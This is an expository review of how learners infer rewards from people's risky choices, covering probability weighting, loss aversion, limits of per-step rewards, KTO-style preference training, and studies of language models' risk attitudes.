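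The defence doesn't cover Anne and Bob's choices. Each is between a sure sum and a lottery, so it counts as a fair test even by the weaker standard, and the usual model, expected utility with added noise, fails those tests. The two papers differ mainly over certainty equivalents. Sung and Wincelberg count reversals on pairs that Keffert and Schweizer would exclude.

Keffert and Schweizer also show that fitting the noise separately for each person helps a good deal in practice. When they reanalysed choices from a 2008 experiment with one noise level for everybody, the standard model compressed the estimates of people's risk aversion into a narrow range. With individual noise levels, its estimates mostly agreed with those from better-behaved models. Using a single β for a whole pool of raters is therefore a particularly bad idea if the aim is to learn how their risk attitudes differ.

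### Choosing the questions

A learner can design informative choices instead of waiting for them to arise. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, describe a person by a cost for each outcome and a risk measure that averages CVaR over different worst fractions of outcomes. Their intended application is automated financial advisers, which need to learn a client's risk attitude from a questionnaire.

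Inferring risk aversion from people's choices requires at least three possible outcomes. With only two, everyone in the model picks the option with the smaller chance of the worse outcome, however risk-averse they are.

A simple case with losses of $0, $50 and $100 shows how three outcomes can separate values from risk attitudes. Suppose a person judges options by CVaR over some worst fraction f, and f is at least 4%. Offer a 4% chance of losing $50 or a 2% chance of losing $100. The CVaRs are

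0.04 × cost($50) / f and 0.02 × cost($100) / f

and f cancels from the comparison. The answer depends only on whether losing $50 is more or less than half as bad as losing $100.

Suppose losing $50 turns out to be exactly half as bad as losing $100, and a person must choose between a 40% chance of losing $50 and a 10% chance of losing $100. Over the worst 10% of cases, the average losses are $50 and $100, so a very cautious person takes the first gamble. Over the worst 50%, they are $40 and $20, so a less cautious person takes the second. The choice switches when f, the fraction of worst cases considered, is 20%, because both losses then average $50. Changing the probability of the $100 loss moves the switching point, so a few such questions can narrow f down.

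Cheng and colleagues prove a more general result. If the learner starts with a finite list of candidate attitudes that includes the true one, then for any two candidates there is a question that people with those attitudes would answer differently. The learner scores each candidate by how bad the person's answers would have been for someone with that attitude, and gives more probability to candidates with lower scores. Even if the questions are random, the probability it gives the true attitude approaches 1 as the number of questions grows.

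The guarantee does not limit how many rounds of questions the learner needs. In simulations with 36 candidates, random questions took up to 5,000 rounds, far more than any client would tolerate. Choosing each question to separate the leading candidates was much faster. But the simulated people never made mistakes, and the researchers leave errors to future work. A learner could combine the method with repeated questions, though this would make the questionnaire longer.

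The researchers also tested what happens when the true attitude is missing from the list. With designed questions, the learner eventually settled on the nearest candidate, while with random ones it did not settle. Settling helps if the nearest candidate is close to the true attitude, as it was in their test, but could mislead if all the candidates are of the wrong kind. For example, these candidates, like the risk measures in the driving study, leave out people who prefer long shots, and asking more questions would not fix that.

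## How a misreading changes the agent's own handling of risk

The standard model has no separate term for risk, so a learner that uses it can account for a rater's attitude to risk only through the reward. The agent then maximises the average of that reward, often under probabilities the rater never considered. Cautious raters can produce a reckless agent as easily as a cautious one.

### The price of a crash

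Suppose a robot can take a quick route with some chance of a crash, or a detour that loses a known number of points. The rater loses 100 points if the robot crashes. The rater values every point equally and has no loss aversion, but weights the probabilities of losses according to Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate, δ = 0.69.

A 1% chance of a crash then gets a decision weight of 3.97%, so the rater will accept a detour that costs up to 3.97 points. The learner assumes that the rater weights probabilities correctly. From enough choices it finds this break-even point and solves

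0.01 × crash cost = 3.97

The inferred crash cost is 397 points, about four times too high.

An agent with this reward that faces a 50% chance of a crash will accept any detour that loses it less than 0.5 × 397, or about 198 points. The rater gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.454 and would accept a loss of at most 45.4 points, so by this measure the agent is 4.4 times as cautious as the rater.

If the training choices had all involved 50% risks, the learner would have inferred a crash penalty of about 91 points (45.4 / 0.5), and the agent would have been less cautious than the rater. To avoid a 1% risk, the agent would give up at most 0.91 points on a detour, while the rater would give up as many as 3.97, about 4.4 times as much.

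For a training risk p and a later risk q, the general rule is

agent's limit / rater's limit = [w⁻(p) / p] / [w⁻(q) / q]

When p and q are equal, the ratio is 1 and the agent copies the rater exactly. A developer who tests the agent only on the risks it was trained on will therefore see nothing wrong. The table shows the most points that the rater and the agent would each give up to take a detour.

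| Chance of a crash | Average loss | Rater | Agent trained on 1% risks | Agent trained on 50% risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 1 | 3.97 | 3.97 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 10 | 17.0 | 39.7 | 9.1 |
| 50% | 50 | 45.4 | 198 | 45.4 |

Even the most timid person would not give up 198 points to avoid a possible loss of 100 in a crash, so no attitude to risk could justify the agent's choice. The same is true whenever the chance of a crash is above about 25%.

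The agent trained on 1% risks overestimates how bad a crash is by a factor of four, but at a 0.1% risk it is still less cautious than the rater. The rater gives the 0.1% chance more than eight times its proper weight, and the agent's overestimate makes up for only about half of that. Feedback about fairly rare accidents can therefore leave an agent less cautious about much rarer ones than the rater would be.

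The agent trained on 50% risks looks reckless compared with the rater, but its limits are only 9% below the average loss at every probability. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the rater's ranking should be the standard.

Mixing questions about small and large risks doesn't solve the problem, because no single crash cost fits both. Suppose half the questions involve 1% risks and half involve 50% risks, and the rater's choices are fairly noisy. The best-fitting crash cost is then about 91, almost the same as with 50% risks alone. Each extra point of crash cost changes the value of a 50% risk fifty times as much as that of a 1% risk, so the questions about 50% risks largely determine the fit.

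### Why a wrong β is different

A mistake about β does not distort the agent's choices in this way. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if a person's β differs from the one the learner assumes, the learned reward is the true reward multiplied by a constant. Multiplying the penalties for both the crash and the detour by four leaves the agent on the same route. Probability weighting distorts the choice because it multiplies only the penalty for the crash. A low β can still make the agent cautious when it averages over many candidate rewards.

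The same paper shows that if a reward close to the true one fully explains what a person does, the learned reward carries over to new probabilities about as well as the person's own behaviour does. The rater in the crash example doesn't meet this condition. The reward that explains their choices at 1% has a crash penalty of 397 instead of 100, and no single reward explains their choices at both 1% and 50%.

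Even a learner with the right model can go wrong when the probabilities change, because reward can move between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards that fit the training behaviour equally well can rank all policies in opposite order once the probabilities change, however slightly. This can't happen in the crash example, where the learner knows everything except one number, so all of the error there comes from the misreading.

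### Long shots

Probability weighting has the opposite effect when the rare event is a gain. With γ = 0.61, a 1% chance of gaining 100 points gets a weight of about 5.5%, so the rater would give up 5.5 points for it. The learner infers that the prize is worth 553 points. Offered an even chance of the same prize, the agent would give up as much as 276 points, while the rater would give up 42.

A learner trained on 50% chances infers a prize of 84 points. Its agent would give up only 0.84 points for the 1% chance, less than a sixth of what the rater would give up.

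So rare crashes in the feedback make the agent too cautious at even odds, and rare windfalls make it too bold. If the feedback contains both, the windfalls win with these parameters. Consider an even chance of gaining or losing 100 points, which averages zero. The rater values it at about −3 points and declines. An agent trained on 1% risks of both kinds values it at

0.5 × 553 − 0.5 × 397 = +78

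and accepts. There is therefore no general answer to whether misread raters produce timid agents or reckless ones. The direction depends on which risks the feedback covered, and on how they differ from the risks the agent meets later.

### Adding loss aversion

Loss aversion cancels out in the choice between a crash and a detour, since both are losses. It matters when the rater weighs a possible loss against a gain.

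Suppose the quick route earns g points if all goes well and a crash still costs 100. With a 1% chance of a crash and λ = 2.25, the rater accepts the route when

w⁺(0.99) × g > 2.25 × w⁻(0.01) × 100

which holds once g exceeds 9.8. The learner sets 0.99 × 9.8 equal to 0.01 times the crash cost and infers a cost of about 969 points, nearly ten times too high. Loss aversion contributes a factor of 2.25, the overweighted crash a factor of 3.97, and the slightly underweighted gain a factor of 1.09.

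The rater wants at least 243 points to accept a 50% chance of a crash, so the learner infers that a crash is as bad as losing 243 points. The learner now overestimates how bad a crash is in both cases, but whether the agent is more or less cautious than the rater still depends on the risks used in training. The agent trained on 1% risks requires 969 points to accept a 50% chance of a crash, four times what the rater wants. The agent trained on 50% risks accepts a 1% chance of a crash for 2.5 points, when the rater wants 9.8.

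The agent thus inherits the rater's loss aversion intact, because a reward function can easily include a constant multiplier on losses. However, it distorts the rater's probability weighting. If you think loss aversion is a bias, you may still object to the agent inheriting it.

Loss aversion alone can also cause errors when the reference point moves. Suppose a rater weights probabilities correctly and will accept an even chance of a crash that loses 100 points only if the other outcome gains at least 225. The learner infers that a crash loses 225 points. The agent then has to choose between a detour and an even chance of a crash. If the designer has fixed the detour's penalty at its true number of points, the agent will accept a detour that loses up to 112.5 points. The rater, who sees both options as losses, would accept a loss of at most 50.

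If the learner had instead given all losses 2.25 times the weight of gains, the agent would also stop at 50. So the learner needs evidence that the rater dislikes losses in general, not just crashes, and it can't get that evidence from choices about crashes alone.

### Simulated people with known biases

Chan and colleagues worked with simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward, which leaves nothing to check an inferred reward against. Their main test used 20 small random worlds, each with 10 situations and two actions. Each action could lead to either of two situations, with random probabilities. Three of the situations each carried an unknown reward with four possible values, which made 64 candidate rewards.

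The learner watched a simulated person for 3, 15 or 30 moves and updated the probability of each candidate reward by Bayes's rule. Chan and colleagues scored it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower scores are better. If all 64 candidates start equally likely, a learner that ignores the behaviour gives the true reward a probability of 1.6% and scores 4.16. A learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality sometimes scored worse than this. Using the wrong model affected the score much more than which bias the person had.

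Biased people were often more informative than perfectly rational ones if the learner modeled the bias correctly. In one test, people crossed a grid of slippery ice with holes to reach one of two prizes. From some squares, a rational person steers away from a hole whichever prize is larger, so the learner gets no information about the prizes from that move. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger prize. A rater's unusual attitude to risk can therefore be useful evidence about what they value, which a learner loses if it treats that attitude as noise.

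The one bias that never beat rationality was the one modelled on prospect theory. Chan and colleagues passed each reward r through the curve

f(r) = log(1 + r) for gains

f(r) = −c × log(1 + |r|) for losses

where c sets the strength of loss aversion. The simulated person then averaged the results under the true probabilities. This bias changes values but not probabilities, so the study does not test the error in the crash example. The closest bias they simulated is again optimism or pessimism.

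Even without probability weighting, this curve can make a person either too cautious or too bold. In the ice grid, falling into a hole is a loss of 10 and the prizes are worth up to 4, so a hole is 2.5 times as bad as the largest prize is good. With c = 1, the curve reduces this ratio to 1.5, so a person modeled as loss-averse fears the hole less than they should. With c = 2.25, the ratio is 3.4, which makes them too cautious. But for a prize of 1, the same person has a ratio of 7.8 when the true one is 10, so they are too bold, because the curve also flattens large losses.

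In Chan and colleagues' tests, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did a learner that assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness, such as steady discounting of the future when the person ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps.

The crash example shows why a rough model can help. Here is what a learner would infer from the rater's choices at 1% if it included probability weighting but assumed various values of δ:

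| Assumed δ | Weight on a 1% chance | Inferred crash cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no weighting) | 1.0% | 397 |
| 0.80 | 2.5% | 161 |
| 0.69 (correct) | 4.0% | 100 |
| 0.61 | 5.5% | 72 |

If the rater misweights probabilities, being moderately wrong about δ is much better than leaving it out. But if the rater weights probabilities correctly and the learner assumes δ = 0.69, the learner will infer a crash cost of 25, about a quarter of the true value.

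These results show how well the learner identified the reward, but not how an agent would then behave. Chan and colleagues did measure behaviour in a simulated driving task where a car merges between two others, but the only bias they gave the drivers was short-sightedness.

### A robot in a crowd

Tung and colleagues studied a case closer to the crash example, a simulated robot moving among pedestrians in corridors, doorways and open spaces. The robot had seven possible actions, such as slowing down or turning left, and they ran each one 50 times to see what might happen. They described each result by five features, including progress towards the goal, distance from the nearest pedestrian and number of collisions. The true reward was a weighted sum of these features, with weights such as 0.30 for progress and −0.25 for collisions.

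Synthetic raters then compared pairs of actions. Some followed expected utility, and others followed CPT with either Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters or stronger distortions, including a λ of 3. Tung and colleagues trained two learners on each group's choices, both using the Bradley–Terry model. One assumed expected utility, while the other estimated the CPT parameters along with the feature weights.

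The learner whose model matched the raters did best. With CPT raters, the CPT learner improved steadily as comparisons increased, while the expected-utility learner's regret stayed higher. With expected-utility raters, the CPT learner's extra parameters only hindered it, and the expected-utility learner had the lowest regret.

Tung and colleagues defined regret as the value of the action the rater would choose minus the value of the action the learned model chose, with both values calculated using the rater's own model. For a CPT rater, this means treating the distorted probabilities as correct.

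Suppose an agent knows that a crash loses 100 points, and must choose between a 1% risk of crashing and a detour that loses 3 points. It takes the risk, which loses 1 point on average. The rater treats that risk as a 3.97-point loss and would have taken the detour, so the agent's regret is 3.97 − 3, or about 1 point. An agent that wrongly believes a crash loses 397 points takes the detour and has zero regret. Low regret therefore shows that the agent copies the rater well, but not that the learner has found the true losses. Tung and colleagues suggest that the CPT learner can separate the two, but they don't report how close either learner came to the true feature weights.

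The simulation's weighting curve also affects how far the result extends. The CPT raters use Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameter values, but with a curve that the economist Drazen Prelec proposed in 1998. With δ = 0.69, Prelec's curve treats a 1% chance as about 5.7%, compared with 4.0% under the 1992 curve, so these raters give rare collisions more weight than Tversky and Kahneman's median subject would.

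However, with only 50 runs per action, the smallest nonzero probability a rater can see is 2%. A collision with a true chance of 1% would not appear in about 60% of such sets. The test scenes were new but came from the same simulation as the training scenes, so the robot was not tested on deliberately changed risks. The crash example suggests that such a change would harm the expected-utility learner more.

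Tung and colleagues call their experiments preliminary and leave tests with people to future work. Neither they nor Chan and colleagues trained an agent on real people's choices at one level of risk and tested it at another. The size of the effect in practice is therefore unknown, though its direction in a given case can be calculated if people weight probabilities as the 1992 model describes.

### What a reward for each step can express

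The examples so far involve a single decision, but agents usually make many. The standard approach gives the agent a Markovian reward at every step, meaning one that depends only on the current situation and action. The agent maximises the average total reward, with later rewards discounted. Caution is hard to represent with a Markovian reward, even when the rater follows expected utility theory perfectly.

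Suppose someone's utility is the square root of their total winnings, and they can take either a sure 50 points or an even chance of 150 or nothing. If they have no points so far, the sure option is worth √50 ≈ 7.1 and the gamble averages 0.5 × √150 ≈ 6.1, so they take the sure points. If they already have 1,000 points, the sure option is worth √1,050 ≈ 32.4 and the gamble averages about 32.8, so they gamble. A reward that ignores past winnings gives each option the same value in both cases, so it cannot favour the sure points in the first and the gamble in the second.

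Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general version of this. Call a complete sequence of situations and actions a trajectory. Their theorem compares two rewards that rank all trajectories in the same order by total reward. If the discount factor d is at least 0.5, one total must be the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant:

total₁ = b × total₂ + a

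To see why this rules out risk aversion, suppose you want the agent to maximise the average of U(total), where U is concave. Because U always increases with the total, it ranks individual trajectories exactly as the total does. If some new reward for each step added up to U(total), the theorem would apply to the old and new rewards together, and U would have to be a straight line, making the agent risk-neutral in the original reward. Skalse and Abate show that this excludes all the usual risk-averse utility functions, including the logarithm and the exponential form that Thornley and MacAskill propose for AI agents.

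The proof works by finding ties. Let d be 0.9, so the steps have weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 10. Suppose each step can earn 0, 1 or 2 points.

- An agent that earns 1 point at every step gets a total of 10.
- An agent that earns 2 points at steps whose weights add up to 5, and nothing at the others, also gets 10.
- A new reward that ranks all trajectories in the same order must preserve this tie. The new value of the middle step therefore has to lie exactly halfway between the new values of the other two.

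Once you choose new values for the best and worst steps, similar ties fix the value of every other kind of step, so the new reward can differ from the old one only in its scale and zero point.

The condition on d guarantees that the necessary ties exist. When d is at least 0.5, every number between zero and the full sum of the weights can be reached by adding up some selection of them. With d = 0.4, the weights add up to 1.67. A selection that includes the first step has a weight of at least 1, and one that leaves it out has at most 0.67, so no selection gives exactly half of the total. Skalse and Abate don't know whether the theorem holds for such low values, but developers usually set d to 0.9 or more.

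If you try to make the agent in this example cautious by taking the square root of each step's reward, the steps earn 0, 1 and 1.41. Steady income still totals 10, but the mixed income totals only about 7.1. The agent now prefers even rewards to uneven ones, although neither trajectory involves any risk.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) both describe a related proof by Michael Bowling and colleagues that a Markovian reward can represent preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, requires roughly that what a step adds doesn't depend on what comes before or after it. (Here γ is the discount factor, not the weighting parameter.) The person with the square-root utility satisfies the first four axioms but breaks the fifth, because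 their past winnings affect how they treat the next gamble. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* argues that anyone who writes down such a reward should ask whether these axioms suit the goal.

### How much the theorem rules out

Skalse and Abate's theorem covers every conceivable trajectory, including those that are impossible in a particular environment. This matters if the environment is a tree, where each situation can arise in only one way. Each situation then contains a complete record of what came before, so a reward at the end can be any function of the total. Skalse and Abate accept this exception but give it little importance, because building such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward would not produce the same behaviour in a different one.

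Skalse and Abate also require the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just to pick out the best one. Agents rarely reach the best policy in complex environments, so the reward also has to distinguish good imperfect policies from bad ones. If a policy always takes the same action in the same situation, a reward of 0 for that action and −1 for any other is enough to make it optimal, but using this to pick out the best policy requires knowing that policy already.

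The theorem also doesn't measure the harm. A reward that can't match a cautious person's ranking exactly might still come close, and Skalse and Abate leave open how large the loss from such an approximation could be. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the loss can be substantial by constructing a problem where the best policy that ignores past rewards falls 0.5 short of the best policy overall, on a scale where each step earns between 0 and 1.

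The theorem limits the earlier argument that a learned reward can represent a rater's risk aversion. The argument holds for a single decision, or when one reward scores the whole outcome, but it fails when the learner fits a separate reward for each step to the choices of someone who is cautious about the total. If that person plays safe when poor and gambles when rich, the learner has to treat some of their choices as mistakes, and the agent will then make the same choice in both cases.

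### Keeping a running total

An agent can get round the theorem if it keeps track of what it has earned. With the accumulated total as part of the situation, the reward for a step can be

U(total after the step) − U(total before the step)

Without discounting, these differences add up to the utility of the final total, apart from a constant. For the person with the square-root utility, a sure 50 points earns a reward of 7.1 if they start from nothing but only 0.8 if they already have 1,000. An agent that maximises the average of this reward will, like the person, play safe when starting from nothing and gamble when it already has 1,000. In Thornley and MacAskill's payment scheme, each payment also depends on how much the agent already has.

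According to *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott introduced this method in 2011 to optimise CVaR. Bäuerle and other co-authors later extended it to general expected utility and to risk measures that average CVaR over different worst fractions of outcomes.

With discounting, the running total needs an adjustment. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call it the agent's stock and update it by

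new stock = (old stock + reward) / d

The division expresses past rewards in present terms. With d = 0.9, a reward of 9 one step ago counts as 10 now. They combined the stock with methods that predict the whole distribution of future rewards instead of only its average. In the video game Pong, they trained a single agent that could aim for different final scores within a range, depending on its starting stock. This is a larger test than in most work on risk, but it concerns how well an agent can pursue a given objective, not how to learn that objective from people.

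The method creates a much larger set of situations. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so they round the rewards. If each step earns between 0 and 1, rounded to the nearest 0.1, a 50-step task has about 500 possible totals, which is manageable.

A running total lets the learner represent caution about the total, but it does not correct for probability weighting. The agent still averages its reward under the true probabilities. The crash example has only one decision, so there is nothing to accumulate. A learner trained on 1% risks would still infer that a crash loses 397 points, and its agent would still take a detour that loses 198 points to avoid an even chance of losing 100.

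## Prospect theory and risk attitudes in language-model training

Unlike the agents in the crash example and the related simulations, many language models learn partly from real raters' comparisons or thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. One popular training method uses a formula based on prospect theory. Researchers have also measured how trained models handle risk, and their results might show whether the raters' own risk attitudes influenced the models.

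### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which trains a language model on single answers marked good or bad. The main alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs pairs of answers to the same prompt. Websites and apps collect far more thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings than paired comparisons, so a method that can use these ratings is attractive whether or not its psychological assumptions are correct.

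The loss function, the quantity that training reduces, starts from the objective of RLHF. There the model maximises the average reward minus c times its drift from a frozen copy of itself, the reference model. The best possible model gives each answer the probability

P(answer) = P_ref(answer) × exp(reward / c) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

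reward = c × log[P(answer) / P_ref(answer)] + c × log Z

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so the log ratio can stand in for the reward, and nobody has to train a separate reward model. KTO calls this ratio the implied reward:

r = log[P(answer) / P_ref(answer)]

An answer that has become four times as likely since training began has an r of 1.39, and one that has become half as likely has an r of −0.69.

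The reference point z is the average r of the answers the model would now write. An answer counts as a gain only if its r is above z, which rises as the model drifts. Calculating z exactly would require generating new text at every step, so KTO estimates it by pairing each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt. The estimate is the average r of these mismatched pairs, or zero if that average is negative. Ethayarajh and colleagues admit that the estimate is biased, but point out that people would also judge an answer against whatever they had seen recently.

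The power curve of prospect theory is numerically unstable in training, so KTO replaces it with the logistic function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), which levels off at 0 and 1:

value of a good answer = G × σ(κ(r − z))

value of a bad answer = B × σ(κ(z − r))

G and B are the weights for good and bad answers, and κ sets how quickly the curve levels off. The loss is the average, over all labelled answers, of each answer's weight minus its value.

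With κ = 0.1 and both weights at 1, a good answer whose r is 10 above the reference point has a value of 0.73. At 50 above, the value is 0.99, so raising the answer's probability further gains almost nothing. The gradient with respect to r is largest at the reference point and about 38 times smaller at 50 above or below it. Answers marked good therefore have little effect on training if the model gives them extremely low probability. This helps when raters mislabelled the answers, but it also keeps the model from learning difficult things it needs to learn from correctly labelled ones.

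### How much of it is prospect theory

The logistic curve is concave for gains and convex for losses, as in prospect theory. But with the weights G and B both at their default of 1, it has no loss aversion, because a loss lowers the value as much as an equal gain raises it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains KTO by saying that a thumbs-down should have a stronger effect than a thumbs-up, but gives both weights the same default value.

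KTO also assigns its weights by label, whereas prospect theory applies λ to losses. A good answer whose r falls below the reference point is a loss, but KTO still weights it by G. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that the two schemes match only once training has put every good answer above the reference point and every bad one below it.

Their practical advice goes against loss aversion. They recommend choosing the weights so that G times the number of good answers is 1 to 1.5 times B times the number of bad ones. With one good answer for every ten bad ones, B would be 1 and G between 10 and 15. Once the numbers of examples are evened out, good answers then count at least as much as bad ones. They reached this range by trying different weights and looking at benchmark scores. Here are two of those benchmarks, for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with B = 1 and equal numbers of good and bad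 answers:

| G | School maths problems (GSM8K) | Hard reasoning tasks (BBH) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1.00 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 2.00 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The top row, where bad answers count double, is the closest to Tversky and Kahneman's median subject and has by far the worst reasoning score. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that a heavier weight on bad answers may still suit tasks such as preventing toxic output. That weight would come from a judgement about the task rather than a measurement of anyone's loss aversion.

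Replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line, labelled risk-neutral, cut the reasoning score from 52.6 to 6.1. This drop can be explained without prospect theory. With a straight line, the value of a bad answer keeps growing as its probability approaches zero, so training can keep reducing the loss by suppressing bad answers, even if that harms the rest of the model. A curve that levels off prevents this whether or not it resembles human psychology. The labels in this test were also synthetic, so the S-shaped curve's advantage can hardly have come from matching human raters' feelings about losses.

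Ethayarajh and colleagues make a broader claim about a family of loss functions they call human-aware losses. Ignoring weights and constants, a loss in this family must apply a non-decreasing function to the implied reward minus a reference point. The family includes DPO and PPO-Clip, the usual algorithm for RLHF. In their tests, two methods from the family did at least as well as two from outside it at every model size, but the difference was significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. The comparison covers only four methods, which also differ in other ways. The definition requires neither loss aversion nor curvature, so a linear function qualifies.

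DPO's curve, log σ(t), is the logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the rater's choice. It looks loss-averse because it is about seven times as steep at t = −2 as at t = 2. But someone who assumes only random error and fits the data by maximum likelihood gets exactly the same curve, so its shape is no evidence that DPO captures how people feel about losses.

### KTO since 2024

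In the original tests, KTO roughly matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. The largest gap was on school maths, where KTO scored 53.5 and DPO 40.0. On a dataset of human feedback, a GPT-4 judge rated the KTO model's answers above the dataset's own good answers 65% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO, with a margin of error of nearly four points on each figure. KTO also beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples.

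KTO has kept that reputation. *SLIME* (2026), which proposes a newer method, still describes KTO as matching or exceeding DPO, and *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) uses it as a standard method alongside DPO and PPO. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the KTO loss to computer code, using execution results as feedback. Those results don't reflect human risk attitudes, so KTO's usefulness there must come from something other than modeling such attitudes.

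By 2025 a bigger difference had emerged between offline training, which uses a fixed set of answers, and online training, in which the model keeps writing new answers that are then scored. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) reports that online versions of DPO, KTO and GRPO (a popular reinforcement-learning method) beat a frontier model 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as the offline versions did.

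They explain the gap between offline and online training with the part of prospect theory that KTO left out. They suggest that people judge a model by a distorted impression of what it is likely to write, giving too much weight to extreme outputs, and that online training comes closer to this impression. Their "humanline" versions regularly update the reference model to a recent copy of the model in training and limit how much any single word fragment's probability ratio can affect the loss. With these changes, offline training performed as well as online training, provided the data were already fairly likely under the starting model.

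The engineering result is useful, but the psychology behind it is an assumption. Liu and colleagues took the shape of the distortion from experiments with money and did not measure how people perceive the probabilities of text. They also found a benefit on mathematics, where a program checks the answer and human perception plays no part. There they could collect new training data up to 64 times less often without getting worse results. A more recently updated reference model and limits on extreme updates could stabilize training for reasons unrelated to perception.

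### What a rater's thumb can carry

The original KTO paper omits probability weighting because people never see the full range of what a model might write. This is reasonable when a rater judges a finished poem, because the rater can see its quality directly. But it means KTO cannot correct the error in the crash example, which came from probability weighting. KTO also does not model how raters choose between thumbs up and thumbs down, and takes the label as given. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that a value function for money gambles is "almost certainly different" from how people judge text.

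Advice differs from a poem because its results may be uncertain even when the text is complete. Suppose a rater is shown a question about a 1% chance of a crash and prefers the answer that recommends a detour. A learner that scores outcomes has to explain this preference by exaggerating how bad the rater considers a crash. A typical reward model for text, however, scores the whole answer together with the prompt, including the stated odds. It can learn to favour the detour at 1% and a different policy at 50% without estimating how bad a crash is. It would then copy the raters' attitude to risk at the odds they have covered. A misreading becomes possible when the model has to extrapolate to other odds, or when someone treats its scores as evidence of what raters value.

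If raters are cautious about advice, we should initially expect models trained on their feedback to give cautious advice. Whether language models are cautious, and whether raters made them so, are empirical questions.

### Fifty models and 178 sample answers

In the best-known study, Ouyang and colleagues gave 50 models five tasks, 100 times each: choosing a label such as "risk-averse", rating their willingness to take risks, choosing how much of $10 to bet on a favourable gamble, picking one of six gambles, and dividing savings between shares and government bonds. The models' bets ranged from nothing to the full $10. Models that scored as safer on an independent ranking were somewhat more cautious, but the ranking explained less than a tenth of the variation on the two tasks with reported figures.

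To test for a causal link, they trained models on a standard set of questions about harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. The effect on Mistral-7B, which had the least prior training of this kind, was dramatic:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take risks (0–10) | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Dollars bet, out of $10 | 5.65 | 1.05 |
| Riskiness of the gamble chosen (1–6) | 4.05 | 2.00 |
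| Allocation to shares (0–10) | 5.84 | 3.49 |

The bet had a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning 2.5 times the stake, so each dollar bet gained 15.5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral model would have bet all ten dollars. When the researchers multiplied the sums by ten, the trained model bet nothing. Training also made the model useless at forecasting companies' investment from their earnings calls, because it predicted almost no change. Versions trained on only one of the three qualities forecast better than the original model.

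Across five models, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo, a 10% rise in the ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in risk appetite. The estimate is less reliable than one would expect from thousands of trials, because the ethics score changed only once per model, leaving five independent data points. Mistral had one of the largest changes on both measures, while GPT-4o barely changed on either.

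The researchers trained the models by supervised fine-tuning on sample answers to 178 questions. They did not fit a Bradley–Terry model to anyone's comparisons or train a reward model, so Mistral's caution cannot have come from a misreading of raters' choices during this training.

### Comparing training stages

In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) compared what they call pre-trained, instruction-tuned and RLHF-aligned models. Each model answered a 13-question financial-planning survey, on which higher scores mean more tolerance for risk, and then chose one lottery from each of a set of random pairs. The researchers fitted many utility functions to each model's choices and checked how many new choices the best function predicted.

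| Model | Survey score | New choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8 | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.6 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.7 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | 27.8 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.9 | 60% |

All six scores fall in the survey's "average" band. The instruct versions are slightly more cautious than the models they came from, by two and four points. The Mistral result was in the same direction but far larger.

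Wang and colleagues conclude that RLHF-aligned models fit utility theory worse than instruction-tuned ones. But their RLHF-aligned group appears to consist of the last two models in the table, a mathematics model and a reasoning model trained to imitate a larger one. The two instruction-tuned models had also had preference training. The comparison therefore provides some evidence about mathematical and reasoning models but very little about the effect of RLHF.

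*Mind the (DH) Gap!* makes a clearer comparison of this kind, testing 20 models on variations of three pairs of lotteries. The models fell into two clusters. The leading reasoning models chose much like a calculator of average payoffs, with correlations from 0.86 to 1. Conversational models correlated with the calculator at less than 0.5, and changed their choices when the researchers swapped the order of the options or recast gains as losses. None of the leading models chose much like the 360 people who answered the same questions, and the highest correlation was 0.42. That correlation ought to be higher if training on human feedback simply passed on people's attitudes to lotteries.

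For some open models, the researchers also had copies saved after each stage of training. They saw no systematic effect from the DPO stage or from later reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and they suspect that the initial supervised stage separates the two clusters. DPO is the stage that assumes the Bradley–Terry model, so this is the closest anyone has come to testing the feedback model's effect on risk attitudes. The test covered only a handful of models and three pairs of lotteries, but it doesn't support the idea that the feedback model is responsible.

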